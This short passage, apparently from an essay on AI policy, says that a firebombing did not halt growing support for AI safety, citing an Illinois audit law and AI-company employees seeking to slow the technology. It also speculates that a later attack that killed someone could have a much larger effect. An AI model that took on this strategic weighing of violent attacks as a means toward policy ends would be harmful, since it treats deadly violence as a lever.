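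The firebombing didn't stop support for AI safety from growing. Within four months, the governor of Illinois had signed the audit law, and employees of AI companies had asked for help to slow the technology down. Support might have grown faster without it, and a later attack that killed someone could have a much larger effect.
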